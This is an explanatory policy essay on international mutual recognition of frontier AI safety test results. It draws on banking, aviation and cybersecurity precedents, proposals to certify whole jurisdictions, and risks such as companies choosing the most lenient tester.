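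The Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, sends reviewers to check whether members have put its minimum rules into their own law, but it does not grant recognition itself. In 2014 the reviewers graded the EU "materially non-compliant" on capital rules, the second-lowest grade, and the EU faced no sanction. Publishing a bad grade for such a large member was still an achievement, because it showed other countries where the EU's rules fell short.

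The committee also found that banks applying the same rules reached different results. In 2013 it published an exercise in which 32 large banks estimated the risk of the same borrowers. For some banks, the differences could have moved a reported capital ratio of 10% up or down by as much as two percentage points. AI regulators could similarly give every testing body the same model, secretly altered to be more or less dangerous, and compare their reports.

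Cybersecurity may be the next test of whether the EU and the United States can do this. In their August 2025 trade framework, they committed to negotiating a mutual recognition agreement on cybersecurity. *A practical path to EU-US cybersecurity mutual recognition* (2026), from DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association whose members would benefit, proposed starting with test results for clearly defined products. The plan would use the 1998 agreement and the EU's existing rules for radio equipment, and add products later if the two sides could show equivalence.

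In June 2026, ten months after the commitment, DIGITALEUROPE was still calling for a work programme and wanted to keep the talks separate from wider disputes about digital policy. Both points are discouraging for frontier AI. Unlike a wireless router, a frontier AI system does not have a fixed design or decades of test methods behind it, and any agreement on AI would be much more central to those disputes. An agreement on routers could at least show officials on both sides how to share sensitive security findings.

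### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions. Countries would agree on minimum standards for frontier AI, and an International AI Organization would check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. National regulators would continue to deal with companies.

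The standards might require licences for frontier models, the companies that train them and the data centres they use. As an example, Trager and colleagues suggest licensing models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, one-tenth of the EU's threshold. Countries could choose their own legal methods of meeting the standards.

Countries would make trade conditional on certification. They would refuse to import products that relied on AI from an uncertified country, and could stop exporting advanced chips to it. In the stronger version of the proposal, a country would have to write these restrictions into its own law to be certified. Punishment would be automatic unless governments found the political will to stop it, whereas international agreements usually struggle because members need political will to punish a violator.

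Aviation safety oversight already works a little like mutual recognition. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well countries oversee air safety and publishes its findings. It cannot ground planes, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it decides that the country's oversight falls short. The FAA makes its own assessments, so it doesn't depend entirely on the UN audit. In shipping, ports can turn away or detain vessels from countries that fail to meet international standards.

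*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) places such audits in the middle of a range of ways to monitor countries' compliance. At the less demanding end, countries report on their own compliance, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The bodies for aviation, shipping and financial crime check whether countries have adopted good rules, and in some cases whether they enforce them. Checking enforcement is essential for AI, since a country could pass a strict law but give its regulator too few staff to enforce it.

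The trade restrictions are the hardest part of the proposal to apply. While airport staff can tell where a plane comes from, customs officers can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified chatbot to design a toaster. A ban limited to AI services and models would be more practical, though Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. People can also download open models from anywhere.

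The threat would also be much weaker against the United States, the most important country. The EU can ban a small country's airline with little harm to Europeans. If it banned American models, European companies would lose most of the best AI systems, and the US government might retaliate. The proposal includes a warning that one large market could leave and others could follow.

The 2023 paper also assumed that leading AI countries would soon have licensing, or something close to it, along with liability rules, but this has not happened. The EU and the three American states require frameworks and reports rather than licences, and the United States has no federal law on frontier AI to certify. Certification would be more realistic if it began with a small group of willing countries and something many jurisdictions already do, such as collecting incident reports. Trager and colleagues also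 suggest starting small.

### How many countries are ready

The World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries, published in November 2026, suggests that few of them are ready for broad recognition. Qiao and colleagues graded each country from S (the highest) to D on 22 measures and counted an S or A as a relatively stable arrangement.

At least ten of the countries (more than 40%) had such arrangements for independent verification and continuing checks on compliance. At most seven (fewer than 30%) had them for recognising certificates, settling disputes and enforcing rules across borders, and the same was true for warning other countries about risks and holding joint exercises.

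The figure for recognition combines several things, which makes it less informative than it looks. Under the grading rules, a country can get an A without any recognition agreement if it has worked with foreign authorities on AI investigations or similar matters, has made a legal decision about a foreign AI provider, and either accepts cross-border complaints or reviews foreign services. A country that had signed an international accreditation agreement and an AI cooperation deal but done none of these things would get a D. The seven or fewer countries at the top are therefore not necessarily the best prepared to accept foreign test results.

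Qiao and colleagues also warn that failing to find public evidence of an arrangement does not prove that none exists. Even so, the figures fit the slow progress in other industries. The report recommends starting with shared methods and joint evaluations, and only gradually exploring mutual recognition of results. That order makes sense because joint evaluations would be useful even if recognition never followed.

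### What could go wrong

Companies might take their models to the easiest tester. Suppose five countries accept one another's test results. Testers in four of them wrongly pass a dangerous model 5% of the time, while testers in the fifth do so 30% of the time, perhaps because they are badly paid or use an old test. A company that chooses the fifth country has a 30% chance of getting a dangerous model into all five, so people in the other four face six times the risk they would face if their country relied on its own tests.

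If officials assigned each model to one of the five countries at random, the average chance of a dangerous model getting through would fall to 10%. Random retests would help less at first. If a careful country retested one in five of the models that had passed, a company that chose the fifth country would still have about a 24% chance of getting a dangerous model through. The retests would help more over time by showing which country's results the others should stop accepting.

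Faveri and colleagues see consistent rules as a way to stop companies from shopping for the most convenient regulator, but mutual recognition can undermine that aim if it comes before countries agree on minimum standards. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which runs testing schemes for electrical goods, has testing bodies review one another and forbids countries from repeating tests. Trager and colleagues explain that this ban stops governments from making approval more burdensome or political. A complete ban would be unwise for frontier AI while testing methods are so unreliable, but an agreement could limit repeat tests to a random sample and to cases with a stated reason.

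Secrecy is an obstacle even between allies. A company may fear that a foreign tester will leak its methods to a competitor, and a government may fear that another government will learn how to build or attack a model. Trager and colleagues note suspicions that some countries used the International Atomic Energy Agency to learn nuclear secrets. Their proposal reduces the risk by having an international body examine regulators while national officials handle company data. Other countries would then have to trust that those officials examined the data carefully.

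The American order of June 2026 barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, which would have shut out British or Japanese testing bodies too. A recognition agreement would need to exempt approved testers from such orders. Otherwise, one government could stop another from checking a model when both were most worried about it.

Poorer countries may be able to accept test results but have none to offer. Some members of the Common Criteria arrangement accept certificates without issuing any, and a similar status would give a country with no testing laboratory access to evidence it could never produce alone. But it would learn little from tests in English about safeguards in its own languages, and it would have little influence over what others tested. Trager and colleagues suggest that an international body could monitor companies for countries that asked it to. The home country would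 still have to impose any penalty.

Without practical support, a certification system could penalize countries for being poor. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* raises the possibility that future rules will limit access to powerful AI in places with inadequate governance, and presents such support as a way to help countries meet the standard. Richer members could pay for it, since gaps in another country's safeguards can also endanger their own citizens.

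Distrust between the United States and China would be harder to overcome. American officials are unlikely to let a Chinese laboratory examine an unreleased model, or to trust its assurance that a Chinese model is safe, and Chinese officials have the same reasons for caution. Recognition might instead develop within separate blocs. Qiao and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, whose aims include promoting safe AI. If its members accepted one set of tests and American allies accepted another, companies selling to both groups would still have to pass both sets.

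Aviation offers some hope because China and the United States use the same international minimum standards. China accepts foreign flight crew licences if the rules behind them meet the UN aviation agency's standards, and the United States applies those standards to foreign airlines. But Trager and colleagues point out that the great powers' interests align more closely in aviation than in AI. Making airliners safer gives neither country a military advantage over the other.

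The United States and China may need mutual recognition least for openly released models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have released model weights, so American and European testers can download and test them without trusting any Chinese laboratory. China cannot do the same with Anthropic's or OpenAI's closed models. Downloading weights also doesn't let anyone check a company's claims about its security, unreleased models or undisclosed incidents. Qiao and colleagues suggest exploring technical checks for some of these claims, such as hardware that can prove what it has run and audits that protect private data. If such checks became reliable, a country could verify a rival's claims without trusting the rival's inspectors.
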